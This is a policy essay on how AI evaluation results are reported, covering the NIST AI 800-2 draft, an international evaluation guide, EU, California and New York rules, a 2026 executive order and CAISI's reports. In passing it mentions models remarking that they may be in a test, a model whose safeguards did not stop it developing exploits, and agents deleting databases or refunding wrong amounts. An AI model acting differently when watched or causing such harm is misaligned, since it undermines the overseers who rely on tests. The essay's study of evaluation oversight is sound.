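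This arrangement resolves an apparent conflict in the guide. The guide expects more disclosure for riskier systems, but the tests of those systems are also the most dangerous to publish. An institute can fully describe its method to the public while showing the dangerous content to very few people.

The public can't check the version it receives against the full one, which is the weak point of this arrangement. Someone in the trusted group could compare the two and state publicly whether they match. AISI and CAISI already run tests together, so either could check the other's run counts and exclusions without releasing any test questions. The guide doesn't propose this or say who decides which bodies are trustworthy.

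### Voluntary guidance

The American government's main guidance on reporting benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, is still a draft. CAISI released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, and NIST had listed no final version by early December. The guidance is voluntary and is written for technical staff at any organisation that tests or deploys models.

Its last part contains three practices on analysis and reporting. Practice 3.1, on statistical analysis, calls for confidence intervals or standard errors so that readers don't take a benchmark score as an absolute measure (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). Practice 3.2, on sharing details and data, suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item alongside the totals, and it describes the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. Practice 3.3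 calls for qualified claims that don't go beyond what the benchmark tested.

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 would have included results for each item if CAISI had applied "consider" more strictly to itself. CAISI has also produced a template for evaluation reports, and the Canadian guide refers readers to it. The guide says such templates are likely to become more common but should stay flexible.

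Princeton University's comment on the draft recommends additions to each of the three practices. Evaluators would report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were, because an average counts a wrongly formatted answer and a deleted database as equal failures. They would also state whether a claim applies to supervised agents or to agents that work alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough for the first and far too low for the second. According to the comment, nobody can properly assess an agent's safety without transcripts. When the Princeton group read transcripts from a customer service benchmark, the most common violation it found was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final scores didn't show.

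The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) raises the needs of non-technical readers, because benchmark results are increasingly used in certification, legal compliance and insurance, where the people relying on a score may never have encountered a standard error.

According to NIST, CAISI doesn't plan to publish the comments, although they may be subject to public disclosure. So outsiders can read only the comments that commenters have released themselves. If a developer asked CAISI to weaken the advice on publishing results for each item, readers of the final version may never find out.

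The best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft. AISI announced it on 23 July 2026, after a meeting of the network in Seoul. Under the guide, evaluators should record whether safeguards were on and justify that choice, document the number of attempts and how they combined them, and report uncertainty. That last piece of advice is easy to miss because it appears in a list of problems to look for when debugging. If a model's output includes a remark that it may be in a test, evaluators should report that with the results.

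The guide covers only automated tests of models, mostly of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and people using AI, as well as the interpretation of results. Most of the disputed claims in official comparisons involve one of these omitted subjects. The claim that GLM-5.2 is similar to a model from six months earlier is an interpretation, the simulated network attacks are tests of agents, and the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits comes from a test of safeguards. The network says that much of its advice also applies to agents and refers readers to other documents for the rest. It may cover the omitted subjects later. For now, an institute can follow the guide and still publish a gap in months without an interval.

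### What the laws require

Binding rules on advanced AI are mostly about managing risk, and their statistical requirements are thin.

| Rule | Who has to disclose | Who gets the information | What it requires on statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | The EU's AI Office; the public gets summaries where necessary | Valid, reproducible tests and random samples of results |
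| California's SB 53 | Large developers | The public | Summaries of results, with no statistical detail specified |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, from January 2027 | The public and a new state office | Much the same as California |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer their models | Government agencies | Nothing public |

The EU comes closest to a statistical standard. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for developers to comply with the binding AI Act. Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means a result must be sound within the test, apply outside it, and come out similarly when the test is repeated. The Code lists large enough samples and measures of statistical significance and power as examples of evidence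 for internal validity, but it doesn't prescribe an interval or a number of attempts.

Developers who sign the Code also send the AI Office a report on each model that could pose the most serious risks. For each relevant test, they include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the office can ask for more. Five samples can show what a test is like, but they are too few to check a rate. If a grader wrongly marks 10% of answers as correct, five random samples will contain no such mistake 59% of the time. The public may see only a summary, from which developers can remove sensitive commercial information.

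SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A summary with no intervals or counts of attempts could satisfy this requirement. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so publishing a badly distorted score might violate it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Companies must also explain how they take account of national and international standards, which could give NIST AI 800-2 some indirect legal weight once it is finished.

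As passed by New York's legislature in 2025, the RAISE Act would have required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. Before the act took effect, New York replaced this requirement with a weaker one that followed California's model of published summaries. The original requirement would have addressed several of the problems in system cards, because records detailed enough to repeat a test must include the version, the settings and the number of attempts.

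### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It directs the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Models above a classified threshold become "covered frontier models", and developers may give the government access to them for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or clearance requirement, and developers can decline to take part.

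A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had finished the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Three days later, officials went through a draft with companies in Washington. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the framework (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Any rules it contains on statistics are therefore secret, as is the threshold.

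The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts that the government must withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. It argues for targeted restrictions and sees no justification for withholding basic information such as the definition of a covered model. This distinction is right, because a published definition would tell developers and the public when the process applies without revealing any tests. The exact threshold is harder to publish, because a developer might train a model to score just below it.

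The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The government then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made with the group that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

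### CAISI's reports after June

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's account, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government. In a statement to the Journal, the White House said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy, without confirming or denying the pause.

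Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded to the report by writing to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 30 June. In the letter, which his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked them to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued, among other things, that its public comparisons of Chinese and American models help businesses avoid unsafe products.

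CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and CAISI and AISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. A report on GLM-5.3 followed in September. If officials did stop all publication in June, the halt lasted less than six weeks.

The three later reports are all about Chinese models, as were the DeepSeek assessments CAISI published before June, so they don't settle whether a narrower restriction remains. NIST's list of the centre's work includes an assessment devoted to an American model only from when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute. A ban on reports about American models could therefore be in force without leaving a visible gap. It would have to be limited, since the Kimi K3 assessment includes results for leading American models with their filters off.

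CAISI tests American models before release, but because reports are missing, the public sees those models' results mainly where CAISI uses them to compare Chinese models against. A reader who wants an official comparison of two American models has to extract it from tables CAISI designed for another purpose, and can do so only for the models CAISI chose to include.

### Who could refuse a report

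A medical journal can send back a trial report that leaves out its exclusions, though journals often fail to do so. A drug regulator has more power, because a company can't sell its drug without approval. An AI developer publishes its system card on its own website and an institute publishes its assessment on a government website, so neither needs an editor's consent.

The European Commission, through the AI Office, comes closest to being a regulator that can demand better evidence. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. It could use that power to insist on proper statistics in the reports it receives, although the public would see only part of the improvement. None of the European, Californian or New York rules covers what a government institute publishes. An institute answers to its ministers and legislators, and people can sue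 for its records.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) contains the most detailed American proposal for changing this. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit companies that audit AI models. Developers who opted in would pay fees into a common fund, and the clearinghouse would choose the auditor for each job. At present, developers can choose who tests their models, which gives auditors who want more work a reason to be lenient.

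The proposal somewhat overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rest entirely on tests by developers or by firms they have selected. AISI and CAISI also test models, though they often depend on developers for access. The clearinghouse would improve reporting only if its accreditation standards included rules on reporting. It could then enforce those rules by withdrawing accreditation from an auditor who left out the number of attempts. But a developer who disliked the standards could stay out, and government institutes would be unaffected unless Congress included them.

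Under the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the classified assessments. Their staff have the security clearances and don't depend on money from developers. Outsiders still wouldn't see the statistics, but someone other than the agency that produced them would have checked them for mistakes.

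Government buyers could act sooner than either plan allows. The federal purchasing agency, which CAISI has agreed to help with testing for USAi, could refuse to consider any score reported without the version tested, the number of attempts, an uncertainty interval and the state of the safeguards. Developers who want the contract would supply these details, and would then find it hard to argue that they can't publish them.

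### Objections to stricter rules

Cost is a serious objection to extra testing, but not to fuller reporting. If one attempt at a long hacking task costs $200, going from one attempt to ten on each of 50 tasks adds $90,000 per model, which is a lot for a centre with $10 million a year. Stating that the model made only one attempt at each task costs nothing and lets readers allow for it.

Outside checks also take time. A 30-day review would have delayed the Kimi K3 assessment until late August, when its warning would have been much less useful. The federation acknowledges that its assessors would add time and expense, but thinks this is manageable because the research centres already have the contracts, staff and secure buildings.

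A checker could avoid the delay by examining a random sample of reports after publication. If it picked one report in five, an evaluator that left the exclusions out of all ten of its reports in a year would have an 11% chance of escaping notice. But a headline may mislead readers before the correction appears.

The Canadian guide warns that overly rigid rules can encourage gaming. If a rule requires only that every score have an interval, for example, an evaluator could choose the narrower interval for benchmark accuracy and present it as if it applied to the model's general ability. A rule that also requires evaluators to name the quantity they are estimating is harder to exploit. Somebody also needs access to the logs, because no checklist can be used to detect whether an evaluator lied about how many runs it made.

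The risk of standardising too early is much greater for methods than for disclosure. Researchers still disagree about how to score cheating, which scale of ability to use and whether to test every model in the same agent program. A law that settled these questions now would probably get some of them wrong. But whatever methods evaluators prefer in five years, readers will still need to know which model was tested, how many times, and whether its filters were on.
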